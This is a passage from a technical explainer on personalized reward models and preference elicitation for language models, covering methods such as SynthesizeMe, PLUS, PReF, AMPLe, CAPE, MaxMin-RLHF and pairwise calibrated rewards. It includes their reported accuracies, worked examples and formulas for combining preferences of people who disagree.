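The validation step is weak for users who have made few comparisons. Ryan and colleagues used data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The median Arena user had seven comparisons, and SynthesizeMe reserves about 20% of them, one or two, for validation. If ten sets of reasons each led to random guesses on two validation comparisons, there would be a 94% chance that at least one set got both right.

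The researchers tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, a set of comparisons, drawn from the two datasets, on which reasonable people might disagree. The table gives ranking accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. Group preference optimization (GPO) uses a small network to predict a user's choices from embeddings of their earlier choices.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
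| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Global reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Global reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the judge. It beat the three vector-based methods on Arena, where the 95% margins are four to six points, but trailed two of them on PRISM. The global reward model did best, partly because it trained on the full datasets, which have many more comparisons than the selection. Adding the persona and examples to the global reward model made no clear difference.

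Much of the judge's improvement may come from the examples rather than the persona. With Llama 3.3 70B on Arena, the persona alone gave 53.7% accuracy, less than the 56.7% the judge achieved with no information about the user. The examples alone gave 62.0%, the same as the persona and examples together. The persona alone did help the 8B model.

### Training the summarizer: PLUS

SynthesizeMe selects among reasons that an existing model proposes. *RLPF* (2024) instead trained a model to write better descriptions, rewarding summaries of a person's activity when they helped another model predict what the person did next. Before training, the summaries often copied their input or included made-up details, such as a mention of *The Godfather* when it wasn't in the user's history.

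PLUS (preference learning using summarization), from Nam and colleagues, trains the summarizer and the reward model together. The summarizer reads a few of a user's past conversations and writes a summary z, usually under 50 words. The reward model then scores two responses from another of the user's comparisons, with z as part of its input. The summarizer's own reward is

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big).$$

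The summarizer's reward is −0.31 if its summary leads the reward model to score the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and −1.31 if the rejected response scores 1 point higher. Reinforcement learning on this reward doesn't require examples of ideal summaries, which are unavailable. PLUS alternates between updating the summarizer this way and training the reward model as usual on the latest summaries.

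Nam and colleagues compared the methods using a small reward model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Information about the user | Pets | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global reward model) | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL user vector | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
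| PLUS summary | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preference, stated in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a reward model that received the user's true preference, but with four types it scored more than eight points lower. Training both the summarizer and the reward model was essential. With two types, combining summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model, with a trained 3-billion-parameter reward model gave only 59.3%. Training the summarizer against a fixed reward model gave 53% at best.

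PLUS also generalized to new animals. After training on cats and dogs, it ranked 93.7% of comparisons between birds and rabbits correctly, while VPL's accuracy fell to 44.8%.

The results for real people were mixed. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants. It scored 62.9% on new conversations with the same people, ahead of VPL (60.4%) and the global model (59.8%). But it scored only 59.7% on 308 people who were not in the training data, below the global model's 62.9%. Summaries from an untrained summarizer reached 62.3% on these new people, so the trained summarizer may have overfitted to the people it trained on. The researchers report a PRISM test set of about 1,000 comparisons, too few to be confident about gaps of three points.

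The summaries can still be useful to other models. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge for new PRISM users from 65.9% to 72.1%, though GPT-4.1 stayed at 74.4%. When GPT-4o received the summaries, its answers won 72% of comparisons with its default answers. But the judge in that test was a reward model that used participants' survey responses, and it had ranked only about 62% of real choices correctly.

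### Helping a person form a preference

These methods all assume that people have a preference before anyone asks. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that people sometimes form one only when asked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) therefore uses a dialogue to help people work out what they want.

The person first names a value, such as respectfulness, then watches contrasting examples of an agent's behavior and explains whether each one is respectful. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others to consider. The person responds and can revise their earlier judgments. The system then asks about the example for which the model's probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest. The whole dialogue becomes the prompt for a model that labels new behavior. Blair and colleagues call this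 model a verbal reward model.

In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a shared farm was being respectful. The reflective dialogue took 16 minutes on average. Each person then labeled 50 scenarios, some of which the researchers used for testing. The verbal reward model's balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that used people's explanations but no dialogue. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person also averaged 59%, and one trained on everyone's labels reached 48%. People meant different things by respect, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features.

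The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but with 30 training labels per person, individual networks reached 79% and a shared network reached 77%. These networks received each scenario as a list of relevant features, and the participants agreed with each other more than in the first study.

Several participants in the first study changed their definition of respect after seeing the model's suggestions. Since they labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue, some of the improvement may come from people adopting distinctions the model had proposed. The study can't distinguish preferences that the dialogue clarified from ones it introduced. Blair and colleagues tested the method only on the behavior of simulated agents, so it isn't known how well it works for a chatbot's answers.

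### Combining a stable persona with the present situation

A single persona, like a single set of weights, represents preferences poorly when they change from one subject to another. *P-GenRM* (2026) instead infers a changing persona, along with criteria for judging the responses. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines a stable persona with the current conversation, which the paper calls an episode.

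EpiPersona first turns each past comparison into a vector meant to capture the lasting reason for the choice. It then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that all users share. Two people who like concise answers can get the same entry, even if one was asking about work and the other about shopping. A language model then uses the user's entries and the current conversation to write a description, specific to that conversation, of the user's values, preferred style and likely intent. A second version outputs a reward instead of a description.

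With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on PRISM was 56.3% with no description, 57.3% with SynthesizeMe and 59.4% with EpiPersona. Without the codebook, EpiPersona scored 57.6%. A purely textual version, in which a large model combined a written persona with the current conversation, scored 57.1%. EpiPersona also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 points when the current conversation differed most from the user's earlier ones, while the two textual methods that Zhang and colleagues compared lost 14.4 and 17.8 points.

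### Choosing between words and vectors

Describing a user's preferences in words can work with very little data. With Llama 3.3 70B on Arena, SynthesizeMe beat the unpersonalized judge once users had supplied five comparisons, and gained about 0.8 points with each further one, up to the 15 tested. PLUS can also learn from ordinary conversations in which the user never compared two answers. On UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, learning this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.3%. VPL and the factorized methods need labeled pairs. But neither these methods nor descriptions in words reliably beat a global reward model for new PRISM users.

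The computation needed for each judgment depends on which model uses the description. PLUS writes a short summary once, and its reward model then scores each response directly. SynthesizeMe's judge compares two responses at a time and writes out its reasoning first. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used this judge to pick the best of 64 responses through a knockout tournament, which takes 63 judgments. Blair and colleagues warn that calling a language model repeatedly during reinforcement learning can require too much computation to be practical.

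**Stereotyping from thin evidence.** A language model can invent plausible details about a user when the evidence is missing. One of the sample personas in Ryan and colleagues' paper describes a 30-year-old called Alex, although the method had received only conversations and choices. Even accurate demographic details would have helped little, since giving the 70B judge PRISM participants' real age, gender, religion and similar facts did not improve its accuracy.

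Different models also described the same person differently. For one PRISM participant, Llama 3.2 3B inferred a preference for comprehensive discussion, while Llama 3.1 8B inferred a preference for directness over elaborate detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro added an interest in art and contemporary approaches, apparently taken from the sample instruction for writing personas, which mentions both.

Other personas are so general that they could fit almost anyone. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a strong match for 56% of the personas from Llama 3.3 70B, and for about 46% when the researchers paired them with random participants. User vectors can be just as wrong about someone, but their errors are harder to see.

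Nam and colleagues suggest letting users read and edit their summaries, but they didn't test whether this improves accuracy. Correcting a SynthesizeMe persona may have little effect if the examples in the prompt still contradict the correction. In EpiPersona, the user can read the description for the current conversation but not the lasting persona behind it, which is a set of vectors.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) collects people's reasons in their own words and uses language models to condense them into a few named dimensions, with descriptions of the low and high ends. The preference model works within these dimensions, so people can read and edit what it has inferred. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains written profiles for a recommender system so that both the text and its embedding can be used to predict a user's next item.

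**Privacy.** Anyone who obtains a written description can read it, and developers can easily pass it to another company's model. A vector is harder to read but not necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned personas may encode political beliefs, health conditions or socioeconomic status, even when the user never stated them. In a written summary, the user can at least find and delete such an inference, but the system can make it again if it later summarizes the same conversations.

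## Learning a new user's preferences from a few questions

A new user hasn't compared any responses yet, so a personalized reward model has nothing to infer their preferences from. Researchers who study recommender systems call this the cold-start problem. The usual remedy is to show the user a few pairs of responses and ask which one in each pair they prefer. Reading each pair takes effort, so the developer has to decide which pairs to show and when to stop. Choosing questions by how much their answers are expected to reveal is called active learning.

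### How much an answer can reveal

Suppose half of all users like brief answers and half like detailed ones. The system shows a new user one of each. People who like brevity choose the brief answer 90% of the time, and people who like detail choose it 10% of the time. If the user picks the brief answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{likes brevity} \mid \text{chose brief}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

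Now suppose the pair consists of a correct answer and an obviously wrong one, and both types choose the correct answer 95% of the time. Whatever the user picks, the system still gives each type a 50% chance.

Information gain measures this difference between the two questions. If type k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of users and chooses the first response with probability $p_k$, the expected gain in bits is

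$$I = H\Big(\sum_k \pi_k p_k\Big) - \sum_k \pi_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the user's choice, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's type. The brief-or-detailed pair yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to fully identify the type. The correct-or-wrong pair yields 0 bits, and so does a pair that both types choose between at random, even though nobody can predict that choice. A rule that always asks about the least predictable choice can therefore waste questions on random choices.

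A second brief-or-detailed pair gives less information than the first, about 0.21 bits if the errors are independent. If the two choices agree, the type they indicate is 98.8% likely to be correct, and if they conflict, the two types are equally likely again. Asking until one type is at least 95% likely takes 2.4 questions on average and identifies the right type 98.8% of the time. Asking everyone three questions and taking the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so stopping early for consistent users saves questions without losing accuracy.

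### Choosing the next question

VPL, whose encoder infers a distribution over user vectors, applies the same idea to whole sets of questions. It samples candidate sets from the existing data and picks the one whose answers should give the most information about the user vector. Poddar and colleagues found that this method needed half as many questions to work as well as random questioning, but they tested it only in simulated control tasks.

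VPL chooses all its questions before the user answers any, so it can't adapt later questions to earlier answers. To simplify the calculation, it also treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Under that assumption, a user's answers to two brief-or-detailed questions would match 50% of the time, but in the example above they match 82%.

PReF, which gives each user a set of weights on shared reward components, chooses one question at a time. It considers all the weights that are still plausible given the user's answers, and asks about the pair whose predicted reward difference could be furthest from the current estimate. If Δφ is the difference between the two responses' component scores, this amounts to choosing the pair with the largest

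$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1} \Delta\phi}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^\top.$$

The sum runs over the questions already asked, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of choosing the first response, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

Suppose the components are detail and humor, and β is 1. The user has answered eight questions about pairs that differed by 2 in detail and not at all in humor, and the predicted probability of choosing the first response was 50% each time. Each answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the entry of H for detail, which is now 9, while the entry for humor is still 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in detail scores 0.33, and one that differs by 1 in humor scores 1, so PReF selects the humor pair. PReF can steer a language model to write two responses with the desired contrast, so it doesn't need to find such a pair in a dataset.

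In tests on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. They also used 15 comparisons per person in a study with 28 volunteers, but they didn't compare chosen questions with random ones there, so we can't tell how much the choice of questions contributed.

### Named qualities and mistaken answers

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning (AMPLe), which learns how much a user values qualities that developers name in advance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Existing reward models score each quality, so AMPLe only has to learn the user's weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. It starts by treating all possible sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice the user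 makes between two responses, it multiplies the probability of every set that predicted the choice by 1 − γ, and the probability of every set that predicted the opposite by γ. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

With γ = 0.1, a mistaken answer makes the true weights nine times less likely relative to weights that fit the answer, but later answers can restore them. If γ were 0, one mistake would rule them out permanently. Each new question uses the pair that comes closest to splitting the current belief in half, as in a binary search.

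For example, suppose the only qualities are helpfulness and humor. Response A is 1 point funnier than B and 1 point less helpful, so a user should choose A if their weight on humor is above 0.5. If the user chooses A, AMPLe assigns a 90% probability to their humor weight being above 0.5. Half the probability now lies on each side of a humor weight of 0.72, so the ideal next pair has one response that is 1 point funnier and 2.6 points less helpful than the other.

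This strategy tends to produce difficult questions. For a user whose true humor weight is 0.7, the responses in the second pair are nearly tied, with a reward difference of 0.08. At a reliability of 5, one of the levels Oh and colleagues simulated, this user would choose the better response 60% of the time, yet the update treats the answer as 90% reliable.

AMPLe still did well in simulations where 10% to 20% of the answers were wrong. Oh and colleagues found that simulated users preferred responses personalized with AMPLe's estimates over responses based on random questions and the same update 76% of the time. The update seems to matter more than the choice of questions, because responses based on random questions and AMPLe's update beat those based on actively chosen questions and an ordinary Bayesian update 61% of the time. The ordinary update assumes that users' answers have a fixed level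 of reliability, so when a user is more consistent than that, it can overestimate how extreme the user's weights are.

With four qualities, AMPLe needed about 20 questions for users who made no mistakes and 40 for users who made some. That is a lot of questions to answer before getting any benefit.

### Starting from earlier users

A system can ask a new user fewer questions by drawing on other people's preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), which learns how people's preferences correlate. If people who dislike a conversational tone usually want formal definitions, a user's answer about tone can also help predict whether they want formal definitions. CAPE asks users directly about named criteria instead of showing them pairs of responses.

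The experiments used simulated users who cared about two to four criteria on average, while the system could ask about 15. The table gives the quality of the final answers on a scale where a generic answer scores 0% and an answer based on the user's full profile scores 100%:

| Subject | Average preferences, no questions | Language model trained to ask five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
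| Medicine | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Mathematics | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Common sense | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |

Most of the improvement over a generic answer required no questions. Asking five questions added four to six points. Five actively chosen questions did about as well as six random ones, so active selection contributed little of that gain. Without the learned correlations, asking questions barely improved on the population average. The language model had 8 billion parameters, compared with about 12,000 in CAPE's model of preferences. Although it was trained with reinforcement learning, the language model asked every user the same sequence of questions in mathematics.

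A system can learn from earlier users without named criteria. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a mixture of previous users and adjusts the mixture after each comparison. The method looks up earlier judgments on visually similar designs, so the new user doesn't have to answer more questions for every request.

### How accuracy grows with more answers

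In their paper on LoRe, Bose and colleagues report that LoRe's accuracy rose steadily with more comparisons from a user, while the accuracy of VPL and PAL barely improved. They also report that VPL's and PAL's representations of the user changed little as comparisons were added.

The researchers point out that VPL's encoder infers the user vector but cannot relearn it. The encoder can only apply what it learned in training, whereas LoRe fits the weights again for each user, so every new comparison can correct them. If VPL's encoder learned to recognize a few broad types, further answers will confirm a user's type without showing how that user differs from others of the same type. The encoder's attention layer also takes weighted averages, so ten similar comparisons may produce much the same vector as three.

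A fixed encoder can't be the whole explanation, though, because PAL does fit its weights to each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that VPL leveled off, while PAL improved slowly from a low starting point. They tested the methods on simulated users who each had two traits, such as a preference for short answers:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
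| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

According to the paper's caption, these figures are win rates against the original model's responses, but according to its text, they measure how well the reward model separates chosen from rejected responses. Either way, VPL was as good as PReF after five answers and did not improve between 10 and 20 answers.

Encoders can do well with few answers. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues tested VRF, their encoder-based method, with one, three, five, seven and nine comparisons per new user. VRF was the most accurate method they tested at every number of comparisons. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 points. In their tests, LoRe scored 59.7% for new PRISM users, slightly below the global reward model's 60.2%, so LoRe's steady improvement may depend on the setup.

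### When to fall back on the global reward

Fitting weights to very few answers can be worse than not personalizing. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on PersonalLLM's most diverse users and found that it ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly for users in its training data. For new users, it ranked 81.1% correctly, compared with 90.5% for the global reward model.

One safeguard is to start from the average user's weights and move away from them as evidence builds up. A simple version uses

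$$w = \frac{n\,w_{\text{user}} + k\,w_{\text{average}}}{n+k},$$

where n is the number of answers and $w_{\text{user}}$ is the fit to those answers alone. With k = 10, the user's own fit counts for a third after five answers and 80% after 40. Developers can choose k by testing on people who were not in the training data. PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't do the same job, because it pulls the weights toward zero, where the model has no preference between any two responses.

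The choice of which two options to compare affects how many answers are mistakes. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), people answer most confidently when the options are an ideal distance apart, and give ambiguous answers when they are too close. People may also overlook a difference the system meant to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which concerns robots, models which features a person attends to in each question. If someone didn't notice a feature, their choice isn't evidence of how much they value it.

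Informative questions can also be tedious or unhelpful. A pair of extreme answers may reveal a lot, but the user has to read two responses they might not want. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measures this burden by adding up how far each displayed answer falls short of the user's best option. If the best available answer is worth 1, the total shortfall is 0.2 for answers worth 1 and 0.8, and 1.2 for answers worth 0.5 and 0.3. Even a system that knows the user's preferences perfectly has some shortfall, because it must show two different answers.

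The CODuel method chooses between six tutoring styles and starts each student from a distribution learned from earlier students. Over sessions of 24 questions with simulated students, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. This was a little over half the reduction possible with the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight.

One round of questions may also not be enough, because a user's preferences can depend on the task. In the tutoring example, a student may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation. CODuel allows for this by including a score for how well each style suits the question. CAPE treats every task as a new cold start, which avoids applying old preferences where they don't belong but means asking the user again each time. AMPLe assumes that a user's weights are the same for every task, which Oh and colleagues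 name as a limitation.

### Whom to question when users share a budget

Developers also have to decide how many questions to ask each person when they collect training data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where a language model predicts everyone's choices from written profiles, and the developer has the budget to replace only some of the predictions with real answers. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so replacing them at random leaves some people poorly represented.

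The paper's method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each person i a utility $U_i$, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of their labels. A real answer has no error. The value of asking person i about a particular pair is approximately

$$\frac{s}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here s is the expected error that the answer would remove, M is the number of pairs per person, and $w_i$ is a priority that the developer assigns. ε is a small positive constant, and ρ controls how much the method favors people whose labels are poor. WAPA repeatedly picks the most valuable question and updates the utility of the person asked.

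With ε = 0.5 and ρ = −5, a question to someone with a utility of 0.7 is worth 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a utility of 0.9. With ρ = 1, the two questions are worth the same. The true errors are unknown, so WAPA estimates s by comparing the predictions with those of other language models. If the first model gives a choice a 90% probability and the others average 40%, s is 0.49. If the others also average 90%, s is 0.09.

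Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on synthetic personas by revealing 20% of the labels. A policy trained on the resulting mixture achieved 75% to 86% of the average gain from having every true label, compared with 50% to 59% for the strongest competing method. With ρ = 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas raised the utility of their labels by 9 to 10 points but gave that group more than a third of the question budget. Setting ρ to −5 shifted some of those questions back to the other personas.

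These priorities had much less effect on the trained policy. On the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, the policy's accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings, whether measured for the average persona, the worst-served tenth or the priority group. Giving a group more of the questions improved the labels for that group but did not make the policy noticeably better at predicting its preferences.

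## Serving people who disagree with one model

Some outputs have to be the same for every reader. A city publishes one notice about a new parking rule, and a developer deciding which requests a model should refuse usually wants one rule for everyone. Sometimes a system doesn't know who is asking. Information about how people differ is still useful in these cases, because someone has to decide how to weigh one group's preferences against another's. A global reward model weighs these preferences by default when it ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, but developers can choose a different objective.

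### Three objectives, three results

Suppose the city can publish a brief, a medium or a detailed notice, and personalized reward models have estimated the rewards for two groups of residents:

| | Brief | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of residents | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward for the other 40% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Average reward | 6 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Reward of the worse-off group | 0 | 5 | 0 |

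Maximizing average reward selects the brief notice. Maximizing the reward of the worse-off group selects the medium one. The third option is to keep both reward functions and select the notice that scores highest under each, which gives the brief and the detailed notice. The city could then publish both side by side.

Another difference is that group size affects the average but not the worst-group rule. If the second group shrank to 1% of residents, the brief notice's average would rise to 9.9, but the worst-group rule would still choose the medium notice.

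### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single policy to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where u stands for a group, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from it. The method works in three steps:

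1. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. It refits each reward model to its assigned users, then repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
3. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

The first two steps need annotator identifiers and a preset number of groups. With two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, the method had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

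The same simulated users show how a single reward model can fail a minority. When the groups were equal in size, the model's ranking accuracy was 66.8% for one group and 70.4% for the other. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained policies with the original model on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 as the judge. Judged by the minority's standards, policies trained on a single reward with a 10:1 split between majority and minority won 45% to 46% of comparisons, while MaxMin policies won 56% to 60%. However, the MaxMin policies learned from groups of equal size. They led policies trained on a single reward from equal groups by 1 to 8 percentage points, differences too small to measure reliably with 50 prompts.

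### When average reward is the right target

The worst-group rule depends on how high one group's rewards are relative to the other's, which can't be learned from comparisons. Only differences between rewards affect choices, so adding 6 to all of the second group's rewards would change none of its predicted choices. But the worse-off group's reward would then be 6 for the brief notice, 5 for the medium one and 0 for the detailed one, and the rule would switch to the brief notice. The average reward would rise by 2.4 for every notice, so the ranking by average would stay the same.

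Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this for rules that combine the groups' rewards for a response into one number. If such a rule must give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices equally well, then under mild conditions it has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant. Giving each person equal weight makes it the average. This excludes the worst-group rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together.

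A developer could make the worst-group rule usable by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's answers, which sets the zero point. The starting model would then partly determine which group counts as worst off.

### Why direct training misses the average

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to make the recorded choices more probable. DPO relies on the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$. Reversing the formula gives the reward difference that a policy implies:

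$$r(A)-r(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right].$$

DPO puts this reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model and minimizes the logistic loss. That works if everyone has the same rewards. If users' rewards differ, the share of people choosing A is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ over user types, where $\Delta_u$ is type u's reward difference. DPO treats that share as σ of the average difference, which is a different number.

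Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who are choosing between summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The long summary's average reward is 0.33 higher than the medium one's. If everyone had that difference, 58% would choose the long summary, but only 49.7% do, because the logistic function levels off as differences grow. Type 1 prefers the long summary by 3 and chooses it 95% of the time, while the other two types prefer the medium summary by only 1 and choose it 73% of the time. DPO therefore favors the medium summary, even though it has the lowest average reward. Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons have the same problem.

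A partial remedy adds a term for how much the reward difference varies across people:

$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V,$$

where d is the average difference, V is its variance, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example, d is 0.33 and V is 3.56, so the prediction falls from 58% to 51%, close to the true share. Developers can estimate V only if they know which choices came from the same person.

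If every type of user judges every pair, training can recover the policy that maximizes average reward by using only the pairs on which all types agree. When they agree, the odds that they prefer A to B are e raised to the sum of their reward differences. In the example, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the odds are 2.7, and dividing the sum by three gives the correct average of 0.33. But the three types would agree only 9% of the time, so training would discard more than 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements.

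The researchers tested the unanimous-pairs method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The test didn't measure the harm from discarding data, because the researchers redrew the simulated judgments for each pair until all three types of user agreed.

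Their more practical suggestion is to learn a reward model for each type, average the rewards, use the average to relabel the comparisons, and then run DPO. So personalized reward models can be useful even when everyone receives the same policy.

### Keeping several reward functions

Any single ranking hides disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions preferring A to B equals the share of people who do. In symbols, the set's share is

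$$\hat p(x,A,B)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the function prefers A and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs is at most ε. In the parking example, the two groups' reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated.

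The main theorem is that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough, however many people there are. This is because if k randomly chosen people each contribute a reward function, the squared error of their vote share on a pair averages p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k functions must do as well as this average, so 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01).

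Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Halpern and colleagues instead build the set one function at a time. They train the first function on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and they readjust all the weights after each addition.

The researchers tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, two to four functions often had a lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is weak, because a single ranking can only predict that everyone will choose the majority's favorite, which gives a squared error of 0.16 when people split 60/40. The functions ranked new responses differently from one another, but the researchers didn't ask people whether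 they liked the results.

This approach needs several judgments on each pair, but no annotator identifiers. It can't recover the real groups in the population from anonymous vote shares. Suppose 60% of people prefer brief answers and 60% prefer formal ones. A set of reward models can match both figures and still be wrong about how many people want answers that are both brief and formal.

A calibrated set could also include an extreme reward function that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing the worst outliers does limited damage to calibration, but the guarantee is loose. With ε = 0.01, one version applies only to functions whose rate of disagreement with people exceeds three times the best function's rate plus 40 percentage points, and those functions can still hold half the total weight.

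Developers can train a separate policy on each reward function. A system can then show several answers, merge them into one, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice may suit story writing, but it would make a safety rule arbitrary.

### Whether rewards are comparable between people

Averaging rewards assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. People's choices provide little evidence of this, because consistent choices barely constrain the size of the rewards. If the second group's rewards in the parking example were twice as large, the medium notice would have the highest average reward, and if they were three times as large, the detailed one would. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by assuming that everyone chooses with the same amount of randomness, so a careful annotator's consistent choices look like strong preferences.

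One reply is to set the scale by convention, for example by making everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. This gives each person a similar say, but someone who hardly cares about the answer counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

Another approach is to accept that the reward scale is uncertain and limit the possible loss. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe results on distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward a method achieves. The results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the Bradley-Terry model multiplies reward differences by a factor η, so a higher η means more consistent choices. When each person makes one comparison and η is large, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2. A policy that always picks the response a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks highest has a distortion of at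 least about η, which could be as high as the order of η².

A method called a maximal lottery achieves the lower limit of η/2 without estimating rewards. It chooses probabilities for the responses so that no alternative would win a majority against it on average. If one response beats every other by majority vote, it gets all the probability. If majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the lottery divides the probability among them. But it doesn't protect minorities. In the parking example, it would always choose the brief notice.

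Developers can also collect more informative data. The survey reports that two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences in a population under certain structural conditions, and that the time people take to choose helps show how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues write that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

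### How far personalization should go

People disagree about how much a model's outputs should differ by user. The case for personalization applies even to safety. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, criticizes current methods for defining safety for the population as a whole. A horror film or a non-halal meal may be fine for most people but wrong for a particular user because of their age, culture or past trauma. Critics of personalization say that a system built to please each person may flatter them, isolate them from other views, or help them do harm.

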